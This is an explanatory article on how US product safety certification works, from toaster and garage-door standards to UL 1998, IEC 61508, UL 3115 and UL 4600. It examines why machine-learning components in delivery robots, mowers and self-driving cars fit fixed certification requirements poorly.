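# Safety certification of software-controlled autonomous products and its use in auditing machine learning

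## How product safety certification works in the United States

Product safety certification is a formal statement, issued by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets stated requirements. In the United States, private organisations handle most safety certification of electrical goods. Committees of manufacturers, users, inspectors and others agree on the requirements, and private laboratories test products against them. The system developed around products such as toasters, cables and heaters, whose designers could write down in advance what the product had to do.

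Makers of delivery robots, self-driving cars and other software-controlled products also need a way to show that their products are safe. Many of these products contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such components fit the existing certification system badly.

### Consensus standards

A product standard is a published set of requirements, usually with tests for whether a product meets them. A consensus standard is one that a committee of interested parties has approved by vote, under rules meant to keep any one party from controlling the outcome.

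The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) oversees this process but does not write the standards itself. It accredits the procedures of the organisations that write them and approves their documents as American National Standards. According to ANSI's *U.S. Standards System*, more than 210 organisations hold this accreditation. ANSI's current rules (ANSI, 2025) require them to let anyone with a direct and material interest take part, to consider written objections and to offer an appeal. ANSI also looks for balance among interests, and its historical test for safety standards is that no single interest category makes up more than a third of the committee.

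UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), which publishes UL standards, sets out its own version of these rules in its *ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025). Voting members fall into eight categories, including producers, testing organisations, local inspectors, national government and consumers. A proposal passes if a majority of the committee return their ballots and at least two-thirds of the counted votes favour it. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes on matters outside the proposal. The public can comment, and objectors receive a written answer. Objectors can also appeal, but only over procedure or membership, so a member who disagrees with the committee's engineering decision has to submit a new proposal.

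ULSE allows any one interest category to make up as much as 50% of the committee, with 33% as a target. Approval takes two-thirds of the votes, so a bloc with more than a third of them can stop any change. ANSI's historical cap of one-third prevents a single category from doing this, at least when everyone votes, but ULSE's 50% cap does not.

The consensus process also does not cover certification. ULSE treats comments about certification labels, effective dates or continuing checks as outside the committee's scope. The committee sets the requirements for toasters, for example, and the certifier decides how to apply them to a particular toaster.

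### The three UL organisations

UL dates from 1894, and three separate organisations now share the name. They took their present names in 2022 (ANSI, *UL Enterprise Rebrands its Three Organizations*, 2022).

- UL Research Institutes is a nonprofit that studies safety risks. UL lists autonomous systems and artificial intelligence among its subjects.
- UL Standards & Engagement, or ULSE, is a nonprofit that develops and publishes the standards.
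- UL Solutions is a commercial company, with shares on the New York Stock Exchange, that sells testing, inspection and certification. It had revenue of about $3.1 billion in 2025.

The three organizations remain connected. According to UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), UL Research Institutes is the sole member of ULSE, and ULSE controls most of the voting power in UL Solutions. In a prospectus for a share sale, UL Solutions said ULSE would hold 94.3% of the votes after the sale. ULSE, a nonprofit that publishes standards, therefore controls a company that earns money by testing products against them.

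The benefits of that control are limited. Rival laboratories may test and certify products to UL standards, and ULSE keeps terms specific to UL Solutions' certification practice, such as "Listing", out of the titles of standards. Philip Koopman, an engineer and principal contributor to UL 4600, the UL standard for autonomous products, writes in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that a developer pays for a copy of the standard but need not hire UL or any other outside firm to assess conformance. ULSE still has a financial interest in the demand for certification through its shares.

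### A toaster, from standard to factory

UL 1026 is the standard for household electric cooking appliances. Intertek, a competitor of UL Solutions, certifies products to this standard and notifies clients when the requirements change. Those notices illustrate what a laboratory does.

One test measures how long a toaster can stay on. According to Intertek's *SUN*, a notice about changes to UL 1026, the laboratory takes three samples, sets each to maximum darkness plus any "Frozen" or "Defrost" extension, and fills it with slices of white bread weighing about 25 g each. It then times how long the main control takes to cut the current. The longest of the three times becomes the maximum operation time, which the requirements for a backup control refer to.

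Another test checks whether the toaster starts a fire. The laboratory runs it with white bread and again with frosted toaster pastries, which Intertek specifies as whole, hard-frosted and strawberry-filled, weighing about 52 g and containing 16 ± 1 g of sugar. Neither the food nor two layers of cheesecloth 203 mm above the toaster may catch fire. The laboratory also deliberately introduces faults. According to Intertek, no single fault may leave both the normal control and the backup unable to open the circuit.

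ULSE's *Style Manual for UL and ULC Standards for Safety* (2024) instructs authors to write requirements with "specific, measurable criteria" and to consider whether a test is repeatable and reproducible. A test is repeatable if the same tester gets close to the same result twice, and reproducible if a different tester in another laboratory does too. Specifying the strawberry filling helps make the test reproducible, since results are hard to match when each tester uses a different pastry.

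ULSE can revise a standard at any time, and anyone may propose a change. It last revised UL 1026 on 9 June 2026, mainly to change requirements for electric pressure cookers (ANSI, *Standard for Electric Household Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*, 2026). The standard also covers topics that its original writers would not have encountered, such as operating an appliance by phone (ULSE, *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*).

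If the toaster passes, UL Solutions may authorise its maker to print the UL Mark on it. IAEI Magazine's *UL Question Corner* describes the mark as the manufacturer's attestation that the product complied at the time of manufacture. The mark gives no assurance about a toaster that somebody has since altered. UL staff have to evaluate the altered toaster in the field to provide that assurance.

UL Solutions then checks the factory, starting with an initial production inspection. The inspection's main purpose, according to UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services*, is to confirm that the product coming off the line is the same as the one originally evaluated, or still meets the requirements. Later visits are normally unannounced, according to UL Solutions' guide for manufacturers (2023). UL Solutions says its engineer picks a sample at random from the line and compares it with the certification requirements.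 Test instruments must be in calibration, and the engineer records any nonconformance in what UL Solutions (2023) calls a variation notice.

This continuing work brought in about 33% of the company's revenue in 2025, compared with 28% for certification testing. Both depend on the assumption that a laboratory can learn about a million toasters from three of them, provided that the factory keeps making the same toaster.

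### Recognised testing laboratories

Some federal workplace rules require equipment that an independent laboratory has tested and certified. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides which laboratories qualify and calls them Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories. Employers can comply with those rules by using products that these laboratories have certified. UL Solutions and several of its competitors are recognized laboratories.

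Recognition covers specific sites and standards. *OSHA Recognizes Norway Site for Product Safety Testing and Certification* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) describes a recent case. Nemko North America applied in July 2024 to add a laboratory in Lysaker, Norway. OSHA staff visited in August 2025 and found some nonconformances, which the company addressed. The agency published a preliminary notice in August 2026, received no comments, and added the site from 16 October. The Norwegian laboratory may certify only to standards that the company's recognition already covered and that the site is equipped to handle. OSHA also noted that recognition gives a laboratory no government authority.

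The government checks the laboratory that checks the product. OSHA's rules apply to workplaces. No general federal law requires a certification mark on a home appliance such as a toaster, and demand for the mark on home products comes largely from retailers, insurers and local codes.

### Cars

Cars are certified differently. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues federal safety standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The manufacturer itself certifies that each vehicle complies, attaches a certification label and can then sell the vehicle without prior design approval from NHTSA or an outside laboratory. European countries, by contrast, require an authority to approve each vehicle type before sale.

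Makers certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA sets the standards. It buys some vehicles and tests them, and it can order a recall if a vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect. The 1966 law requires the standards to be in objective terms, so, like the toaster tests, they state a condition and a result that anyone with the right equipment can measure. But NHTSA wrote most of them for vehicles with a human driver, so a car can meet every rule on brakes and headlamps without anyone having tested whether its software drives well. Members of Congress have proposed separate rules for automated vehicles in the SELF DRIVE bill.

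### Terms for judging a product

Certification ends in a statement that a product complies. An audit checks a system, its records or its maker against stated criteria, and may end without a certificate. Assessment is the broader term for judging whether a product and the evidence about it are good enough. An independent assessor is outside the development team but may work for the same company. Koopman notes that UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but not one from outside the company.

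Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with harm from faults in electronics and software. The rule that one fault must not disable both toaster controls is one example. For a delivery robot, a functional safety engineer would ask what happens if a wheel sensor fails or a memory chip returns the wrong value. Functional safety does not cover accidents in which every part works as built but the robot still fails to recognise a child in a Halloween costume.

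The robot's safety also depends on where it goes. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, for example pavements in one town, in daylight, below 6 km/h and without snow. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Each claim in the argument needs support. For example, braking tests on wet pavement would be part of the evidence for the claim that the robot stops before it touches a pedestrian.

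### A thermostat and an image classifier

A safety rule for an electric heater might require the thermostat to cut the current whenever its sensor reads 80 °C or more. This rule defines the correct response to every temperature the sensor can report, so a tester can warm the sensor to 79, 80 and 81 °C and mark each result right or wrong.

A robot mower might use an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, in this case "person" and "no person". Its designers might collect 100,000 photographs and have people label each one. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. The designers use training because nobody knows how to write a rule for which arrangements of pixels show a person. The labels give the right answers only for those 100,000 photographs. A colour picture just 224 pixels square, with 256 levels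 for each of three colours, can take 256 to the power of 150,528 forms, a number with more than 360,000 digits.

No laboratory tests a toaster with every possible food. Engineers understand roughly what makes food burn, so a sugary pastry can stand in for many other foods. A tester has much weaker grounds for expecting a classifier that recognised one crouching gardener to recognise the next, and this is the real obstacle, rather than the number of possible cases. UL's *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites a report that three small stickers on the road could cause a Tesla on Autopilot to steer into the wrong lane.

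A committee could still specify part of the behaviour, for example by requiring the mower to stop its blades within a set time when a test dummy appears two metres ahead. Laboratories could repeat that test as faithfully as the one with the pastry, but the result would cover only the dummy in the poses that the committee chose. A test on 1,000 new photographs would cover more situations, but if the classifier missed a person in ten of them, the tester would have no written rule for whether that was a failure. Somebody has to decide what rate of misses is tolerable, and whether the photographs resemble the gardens where people will use the mower.

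UL described the same difficulty in its comment. It wrote that engineers could still work out which outcomes might be unacceptable in ordinary programmable electronics and test for them, but that machine learning would probably need new methods. UL was partly concerned about products that keep learning after sale and so no longer behave as they did in the laboratory. Many learned components avoid that problem because they stay fixed between updates, but they still have no full specification.

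Engineers and regulators disagree about what should replace the missing specification. Some think experts should still publish a fixed list of requirements for these products, and a certifier should approve a product that meets them. Others think the maker should argue in a safety case that its particular product is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor should examine the argument. A third group thinks approval should depend on measured performance, such as how often the product causes harm compared with a person doing the same job.

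## The case for fixed requirements and a certification mark

Certifying autonomous products against a fixed list of requirements would keep the method that works for toasters. Garage doors are a useful test case because a motor-driven door can trap a child and federal law has relied on a UL list of requirements for them since 1991.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) requires the motor unit to be able to reverse a moving door within 2 seconds and to have a connection for an external sensor. On most doors, this sensor is an electric eye covering the space underneath. A 30-second timer reopens any door that has not fully closed in that time, and a handle lets a person detach the door from the motor.

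Any competent laboratory can time a door, so two laboratories should agree on whether it reverses within 2 seconds. The limit is the same for every maker, so products can be compared. Installers fit 5 to 7 million of these motor units a year. The Commission's staff found 19 firms selling them in the United States, 14 of them apparently small, and put conformance with the 2017 edition of UL's standard at "virtually 100 percent" before the government had adopted that edition. The staff based this estimate on company information and industry contacts, and it does not show whether injuries fell.

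A published list particularly suits small firms. Their engineers know before they start what the door has to do, and they don't have to persuade an assessor that 2 seconds is quick enough. A list also lets all makers benefit from what one maker learns. When people began closing garage doors remotely by phone, UL added requirements for alarms and for keeping the entrapment protection working. Such a revision becomes part of the federal rule unless the Commission objects within 30 days.

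Buyers can look for a certification mark, even though most of them cannot judge a control circuit. In 2013 UL introduced a mark with an identifier that buyers can use to look up the product in an online directory.

### UL 1998: software

UL 1998, the UL standard for software in programmable components, applies the same approach to code. According to GlobalSpec's *Software in Programmable Components*, it covers embedded software whose failure could cause fire, electric shock or injury. *Software Safety and Certification* (Cox, 2004), a UL talk to switchgear engineers, goes through the second edition. An electric heater that must switch off at 80 °C can illustrate the steps.

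The maker begins with a hazard analysis, which identifies what could do harm, how that could happen, and how the design addresses it. For the heater, the harm is fire. In fault tree analysis, engineers can work backwards from the fire to its possible causes, such as a relay stuck closed or a sensor that reads 20 °C too low. In failure mode and effects analysis, they assume that a single part fails and trace the consequences through the heater. Cox warned that both methods came from hardware engineering and assume that hardware and software are separate.

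The maker then has to show traceability, meaning a documented link from each hazard to the requirement that addresses it, the code that implements the requirement and the tests of that code. For the heater, the documents would link the hazard "fire from overheating" to the requirement "cut the current at 80 °C", and that requirement to the few lines of code that compare the sensor reading with 80. A reviewer can then start from any hazard and find the relevant code. Cox asked for adequate test coverage of every logical path through which software could lead to an identified hazard.

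UL 1998 also has requirements for partitioning, which separates safety-critical code from everything else. If the heater's display software can reach the temperature check only through a defined interface, a reviewer can concentrate on the temperature check. Cox also gave a commercial reason for partitioning, saying that it lowers the cost of the first review and shortens later reviews of updates.

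Fault handling deals mainly with the chip that runs the program. The software must detect every hardware failure identified in the hazard analysis, including failures in memory, the clock, the data paths and the program counter, which keeps track of the next instruction. The heater might write a pattern into memory at start-up, read it back, and leave the current off if the two differ. After a failure, the product must end up in a predictable state that harms nobody.

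The maker writes a test plan with acceptance criteria for each phase of development, tests the system both in normal function and under stress, and keeps all the results, including the bad ones. People from outside the design team do the final validation. The maker must also give evidence that its software tools are fit for use. UL counts even a reset button as a possible user interface that needs attention.

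All this tells an assessor what to look for, but UL 1998 is less specific than the toaster standard. Cox said that it sets objectives and criteria for tests but leaves out the procedures, because software functions vary too much for a single procedure. Two makers of similar heaters may therefore choose different tests, which makes their results harder to compare. In the same talk, Cox described the "safety file" used with IEC 61508, the international functional safety standard, as documented evidence that makes a convincing argument that a system is adequately safe for a given application and environment, which is nearly the definition of a safety case. Software certifiers were therefore already combining fixed requirements with argument two decades ago.

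The standard also has a limited reach. According to GlobalSpec, its requirements apply when another standard or product requirement refers to them, and they supplement that standard. They cover non-networked software, which Cox defined as software running on processors within the same physical system. The software of a delivery robot that sends its pictures to a remote computer for analysis does not fit that definition. GlobalSpec lists the December 2013 edition as active.

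### UL 991 and UL 3300: electronics and robots

UL 991 is a set of tests for safety-related controls that use solid-state electronics. Even if a heater's control program is correct, the heater may still catch fire if moisture or electrical interference disrupts the circuit that runs the program.

The garage door rule shows how a laboratory uses the standard. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) version, the tester first performs a failure mode and effects analysis on the circuit that protects people from entrapment. A flow chart in the regulation defines the critical conditions for both this analysis and the tests that expose the circuit to environmental stress and switch its power on and off. Another test applies short bursts of electrical interference, like those from nearby switches and motors, at a severity the regulation sets for garage doors.

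These tests give repeatable results, but a committee still has to maintain them. In 2018 the Consumer Product Safety Commission said that UL 991 was being phased out and that UL/IEC 60335-1, an internationally harmonised standard for household appliances, would eventually replace it. The Commission allowed manufacturers to use requirements drawn from that standard as an alternative.

UL 3300 extends product certification to robots for service, communication, information, entertainment and education. The Standards Council of Canada's *Standard for Safety for Service, Communication, Information, Entertainment and Education Robots* describes a joint project with the United States to write general requirements for them. These requirements exclude robots whose function another product standard already covers, such as robot vacuum cleaners and toy robots.

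According to Business Wire, UL Solutions has certified Tally, a robot made by Simbe that moves through shops scanning the shelves. It was the first robot for public spaces that UL Solutions had certified, and the evaluation covered the charging dock as well as the robot. Fixed requirements suit hazards such as electric shock from the dock or a tall robot tipping over, because these exist whether or not the robot's software uses machine learning. A requirement that Tally recognise every shopper would be much harder to write.

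### What IEC 61508 assumes about software

IEC 61508 covers safety functions in electrical and programmable systems across many industries. *Functional safety concepts in motor control* (Fernando, 2006) explains the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. For a safety function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 permits one dangerous failure per 100,000 to 1 million hours, while SIL 4 permits one per 100 million to 1 billion hours.

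Those rates suit parts that fail at random. A programming mistake is present from the first day, so for software the standard prescribes working practices, such as record-keeping, that become stricter at higher levels. Using a checklist from the 61508 Association (2023), the assessor looks for the details of every modification, the reason for it, an analysis of its impact and its approval.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also grades individual design techniques, and it marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers only software that repairs its own faults, and it predates most of the neural networks now in products, so it does not settle whether a neural network may be used to detect pedestrians.

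The wider problem is with the methods that the standard assumes engineers will use. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) finds a gap between how engineers build AI and the techniques conventional safety standards recommend. It concludes that makers will have to close the gap with "alternative safety arguments". According to the guide, traditional arguments depend on proving that a system behaves deterministically and that its behaviour is safe across all its functions.

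A classifier with fixed parameters will normally give the same answer to the same picture, so determinism is often the smaller difficulty. Predicting its answer to a new picture is much harder, and the methods in UL 1998 and IEC 61508 give engineers little help with this, as the robot mower example shows.

Traceability means linking a written requirement to identifiable code. The mower's designers have no such requirement. The classifier also produces each answer from a very large number of values together, and a reviewer usually cannot identify which ones are used to recognize crouching gardeners.

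Test coverage is also much less informative for a machine learning model. In the heater, a tester can check that the tests have exercised the branch that cuts the current. A typical image classifier performs almost the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single photograph may exercise nearly all of its code, but the tester would learn almost nothing about how the classifier responds to people in the garden.

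Self-diagnosis will detect a corrupted memory chip but not a picture the classifier has misread. Partitioning can still separate the classifier from the display software. Within the classifier, however, more training on pictures of children can change the results for pictures of adults, so the maker cannot assume that a repair affects only the errors it was meant to correct.

*Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report that ISO and IEC published in 2024 as TR 5469, divides the problem up. It contains guidance, with no requirements for a certifier to apply. It first sorts AI technology into three classes:

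- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and other methods of achieving them.
- Class III is technology for which no known set of methods gives enough assurance.

TR 5469 separately grades how the product uses the AI. At the most critical level, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety function. At other levels, it only provides diagnostic information, or engineers use it to develop the system. AI components outside the safety function rank lower still if they can affect safety indirectly, and lowest if the design separates them well enough that they don't affect it. A small neural network that stops a saw blade could therefore need more scrutiny than a large one that recommends music in a car. Carmakers have their own guidance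 on safety and AI in ISO/PAS 8800.

Grading by use also suggests a way to keep the fixed list of requirements. If engineers can move the learned component out of the safety function, a certifier can apply that list to the rest of that function.

### A simple monitor over a learned component

Defenders of fixed requirements mainly propose putting a conventional monitor over the learned component. The learned component runs the product most of the time, but the monitor, a simple device, can overrule it when a measurement crosses a limit. A laboratory certifies the monitor.

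Fernando's example of a household motor shows the principle without any AI. The motor can jam, overheat and start a fire. Its only safety function is protection against overheating, and shutting it down is a safe response. A learned program could control the motor's speed, perhaps to save electricity, and a separate thermal cut-out would still protect the house. The cut-out's designer would not need to know why the program had made a bad decision.

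A garage door can work the same way. Suppose a learned program closes the door when it infers that the family has left, and it is wrong. The electric eye detects a child in the opening, or the motor unit reverses when it meets resistance. If neither works, the 30-second clock reopens a door that cannot close. A laboratory can test all three safeguards without examining how the program made its inference.

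A delivery robot needs a little arithmetic. Suppose it travels at 6 km/h, or about 1.7 metres per second, its monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 0.33 metres while the monitor reacts and 0.69 metres while braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) ≈ 1.03 m

The designer could fit a laser scanner and write a rule that cuts power to the wheels whenever anything solid stands within 1.2 metres of the robot's path. A tester can place a post at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 metres and mark each result right or wrong, much as with the heater. Whatever route the learned planner chooses, the robot will still stop before it reaches a person standing in front of the scanner.

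The benefit can be large. If the planner steers toward a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to catch one in 1,000 of these errors, a collision happens about once in a million hours. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If half of the planner's errors happen in thick fog, and the monitor always fails in fog, collisions in fog alone happen about once in 2,000 hours.

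The monitor also has to detect the hazard independently. A thermal cut-out can do this because temperature is the hazard, or close to it. The robot's scanner measures distance, which is a reasonable substitute at walking pace if people will tolerate a machine that stops for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes. The scanner may still miss a glass door, the edge of a kerb, or a hand that reaches in above the beam.

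At higher speeds the substitute fails. A car at 100 km/h with the same reaction time, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, needs about 61 metres to stop. On a bend, the 61 metres straight ahead may contain a road sign, an oncoming lorry in its own lane or a plastic bag. A monitor that brakes for all of them makes the car useless and rear-end collisions more likely. To brake only when necessary, the monitor has to distinguish a bag from a child and predict where the child will go. Designers use learned components for that job, so using them in the monitor would bring back the problem it was supposed to remove.

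Stopping a product after a fault may not be safe. Fernando distinguishes controls that can shut down when they fail from controls that must keep working. A washing machine with a jammed motor can stop, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has to keep steering until it reaches somewhere safe.

Monitors therefore work well for slow machines and for hazards that a simple sensor can measure, as in many household appliances and some robots. For faster machines they can catch some failures, but someone still has to assess the learned component itself.

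### UL 3115: a list for AI products

UL Solutions has tried to write a general list for that judgement. It published UL 3115, the *Outline of Investigation for Safety of AI-Based Products*, on 31 October 2025 and announced a certification service for it three days later (UL Solutions, 2025). An outline of investigation is a set of requirements that the company writes for a technology with no established UL standard. It does not need the committee vote that a consensus standard requires.

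This makes an outline quick to write and revise, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. It also means that the company selling the assessments wrote the criteria. A product that meets an outline may still carry a UL Mark, and it is easy to miss the difference between an outline and a standard. The *Fortune* article *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap* (Brady, 2026), for example, uses the word "standard" in its headline.

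UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* groups the topics under three headings:

- Technical topics are robustness and reliability, risk management, quality management, and functional safety that depends on AI.
- Ethical topics are fairness and bias, and data privacy and protection.
- Governance topics are data collection and analysis, documentation and reporting, and management of the product through its life cycle.

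Human control and oversight fall under both ethics and governance, while transparency and explainability apply across all three headings. For the robot mower, an assessor might ask under robustness how rain on the lens affects the classifier, and under data collection whether the training photographs include children and people lying down. The questions are sensible, but the public description gives no pass mark for any of them. UL 1026, by contrast, specifies what a toaster must withstand and how the laboratory should test it.

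UL 3115 applies across product types, and UL Solutions intends it to be used alongside each product's own standard, so the mower would still need its ordinary electrical and mechanical tests. The company's examples of suitable products include machinery fault detection, heating and cooling control, object recognition, and customer service programs that use large language models. They also include circuit breakers in which AI performs a protective function, so the outline covers cases where the learned component is the safety device.

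Organisations already had general guidance on managing AI, including a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* says that both address how an organisation manages AI, whereas the UL 3115 outline addresses whether a specific product is safe for its intended use. The company sells a separate service that verifies marketing claims about privacy, transparency and the reproducibility of an algorithm's results.

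An assessment may have six stages. The client and the assessor first agree on the intended use and the AI functions to be assessed, and then settle which requirements apply. Next, the assessor examines the product and its user interface, including any control that lets a person override the AI. The assessor then reviews quality and risk management, followed by the design and the test evidence. Finally, the assessor reports the findings, the client deals with any problems, and UL Solutions decides whether to issue a certificate.

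UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) give the company sole authority to identify the applicable requirements, which can include its own outlines and recognised standards. If no criteria exist for a product, the company may develop them. This is practical for a new kind of product, but it weakens the claim that every maker faces the same requirements.

### The first certificates

UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026. One went to Qcells for an AI agent in an energy management system for data centres. The agent forecasts electricity generation, demand and grid conditions, coordinates the site's equipment and advises its operators. The other went to Omniconn, a company in the United Arab Emirates, for version 4.0 of a platform that connects a building's cooling, sensors, fire systems and other equipment.

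According to the announcement, the assessments confirmed that the systems were robust, reliable, transparent and accountable, and had safeguards for human oversight. The announcement contains no error rate or threshold for either product, so a data centre operator could not learn from it how often the Qcells agent misjudges demand.

UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations*, an undated case study of Omniconn, describes an office building on a day that warms up earlier than forecast. The platform detects that rooms facing the sun are heating unusually fast and recommends more cooling in those zones. An operator can approve, change or reject the recommendation. A poor recommendation would waste electricity or make people uncomfortable. The case study says the platform also coordinates fire and safety signals and starts some automated procedures. Mistakes there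 could have more serious consequences.

UL Solutions examined whether the platform stays reliable as it becomes more autonomous, whether operators can understand and override its recommendations, and whether it has suitable cybersecurity and governance controls. Omniconn said the process made it write down practices its teams already followed. It had to establish who was responsible for decisions about AI risk and how operators would learn about the AI's limitations. This account comes from a certifier and its customer promoting the service, but the benefit is plausible, because engineers often discover that nobody is responsible for a risk when they have to enter a name on a form.

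In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview dated 14 May, the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that it was delivering its assessments "entirely through document review" and that "physical testing is not taking place". Clients submit documents that show how they built their systems.

Other statements are harder to reconcile with this. Later in the same interview, Slone said that, at a basic level, "we test how a system responds under different conditions". The Omniconn case study lists "targeted technical examination" alongside the review of documents and processes, and the service terms allow for code review and product demonstrations. These statements could all be true if UL Solutions examines the client's code, demonstrations and test results but runs no tests of its own. It is still unclear how much the assessors observed directly in the first two cases.

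The lack of physical testing matters less for a building management program than it would for a mower, whose blades can injure people. But a laboratory could still test the program independently, for example by giving the Qcells agent a year of weather and demand data that its developers had never seen and publishing its forecast errors. A document reviewer relies on the tests that the maker chose to run, and a second reviewer might judge the same file differently. Buyers can recognise the mark as easily as they would on a toaster, but it is no longer based on the repeatable measurement that made the toaster's mark informative.

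### What a certificate covers

Slone said in May that certification means a product met defined requirements at one point in time, for a specific version and use. It does not mean the technology is free of risk, or that UL Solutions has approved it permanently. Omniconn's certificate is for version 4.0 of its platform, so a customer running a later version would have to check whether it still applied.

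Under the service terms dated 20 February 2026, a certificate lasts three years. UL Solutions schedules surveillance every year and charges for it separately. For a toaster, surveillance means comparing a sample from the production line with the certified design. For an AI product, the stated purpose of surveillance is to confirm that the maker has adequate processes for continuing to meet the requirements.

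The maker must report every change to the product, and UL Solutions decides whether the change needs another assessment. An unreported change invalidates the certificate. Applying these rules to a product that its maker retrains every week is a separate problem, which also arises for UL 5500, the UL standard on remote software updates.

After the sale, the maker must also keep records of complaints and promptly tell UL Solutions if the product no longer meets the requirements or could create a substantial hazard. UL Solutions can withdraw the certificate if the maker fails a surveillance audit, misuses the mark or breaks the agreement. These conditions give the certifier information that a single review would not, though much of it has to come from the maker.

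A certificate covers AI safety only, and it does not extend to a larger product that contains the certified one. If a mower company buys a certified object recogniser, the mower remains uncertified. The restriction is sensible because a component that works well in a warehouse may fail in long grass. However, buyers could easily think the component's mark covers the mower, especially if the mower company uses it in advertising.

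The terms also bar clients from implying in advertising that UL Solutions endorses, certifies or guarantees the product, even though the company calls products certified in its own announcements. UL Solutions limits its liability to the fees the client paid for the service. Neither rule makes an assessment worse, but the contract does not support treating the mark as a promise of safe behaviour.

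### Progress towards a consensus standard

Slone said in May 2026 that something like UL 3115 may eventually become a UL standard. Two months later, UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026) still described UL 3115 as an outline of investigation.

Other organisations have started work on common requirements. PACT AI is a coalition of businesses, technical specialists, AI insurers and civil society representatives. According to MyChesCo's *SolasAI Joins Coalition to Set AI Assurance Standards*, it wants shared standards and professional practices for verifying AI systems. In September its executive director, Bri Treece, appeared with Slone (2026) on the *Lawfare* podcast *Scaling Laws* to discuss what AI assurance can learn from other industries and why evaluation has to continue after a product's release.

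Sending UL 3115 to a committee would address the complaint that a certifier wrote the requirements it certifies against. The committee would still have to set a tolerable miss rate for a mower's classifier and find a test that gives the same result in two laboratories.

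## The case for an argued safety case: UL 4600

Under UL 4600, the UL standard for autonomous products, the maker writes a safety case for its own product, and assessors judge it against the standard. The standard sets no tolerable miss rate and prescribes no laboratory test.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety firm Edge Case Research, explained these parts to a mine-automation group by pairing claims with the question "What does safe mean?", arguments with "Why do we think it's safe?" and evidence with "Where's the data?" Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims supporting each claim above them, and evidence such as test results or inspections supporting the lowest claims.

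Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that most arguments in safety cases are inductive, so the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, a hundred successful braking tests on wet pavement support the claim that a delivery robot will stop on the next wet day, but the robot could still skid. Wagner and Carlan trace safety cases to British rules of the 1980s, which required operators of hazardous chemical sites to argue in writing that they had dealt with their hazards.

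### Why the drafters standardised the argument

The idea for UL 4600 came out of a UL event on 26 April 2018, a month after an Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Mike Wagner, the chief executive of Edge Case Research, spoke there about self-driving vehicles. Deborah Prince, who managed standards programmes at UL, then began discussing a standard with him. Philip Koopman, Edge Case Research's chief technology officer, became the lead technical contributor.

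UL 4600 leaves the choice of sensors, computers and software to the maker. Prince expected people to assume that UL would instead prescribe parts and tests, as it does for toasters. The drafters left the choice open because in 2020 nobody was selling self-driving cars in volume, and the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it. A rule requiring lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, would have imposed one design on companies still trying several.

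Koopman told Mobility Engineering that the drafters were standardising "the safety case", not the product. A company can build whatever vehicle it likes but has much less freedom in how it explains that the vehicle is safe. Koopman thinks outsiders have reason to believe the explanation only if the company follows the standard's rules in writing it.

Koopman also pointed to a standard for infusion pumps, medical devices that deliver drugs to patients. It helps ensure that makers do not overlook items on a list of possible hazards. UL 4600 has a much longer list, whose entries Koopman called the "Did you think of that?" items. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road.

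Some engineers objected that it was too early for a standard, which might lock in outdated technology. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman replied that UL 4600 requires no specific technology or design approach, and that the committee can revise it without waiting five years between editions.

This flexibility makes UL 4600 harder to apply. An engineer can design a toaster to UL 1026, but Nat Beuse, who headed safety at Uber's self-driving unit and sat on the UL 4600 committee, said that nobody can pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it. A small robot company using the standard gets hundreds of pages of topics and has to work out for itself what would be a good enough answer to each one.

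Edge Case Research, which supplied the first draft, helps developers of autonomous vehicles with safety and also does assessments, so a standard that calls for safety cases was good for its business. But its reasoning doesn't depend on that interest, because any committee would have struggled to write a fixed pass mark for a learned component.

### Three editions

Underwriters Laboratories, the nonprofit now called UL Standards & Engagement, published the 281-page first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, on 1 April 2020. The 31 committee members came from organisations including Aurora, Intel, Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the Center for Auto Safety and the US Department of Transportation, and they approved the text after receiving hundreds of comments. The standard describes a general framework and uses light road vehicles as its example. The drafters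 expected many of the same topics to apply to other autonomous ground vehicles, which would include delivery robots.

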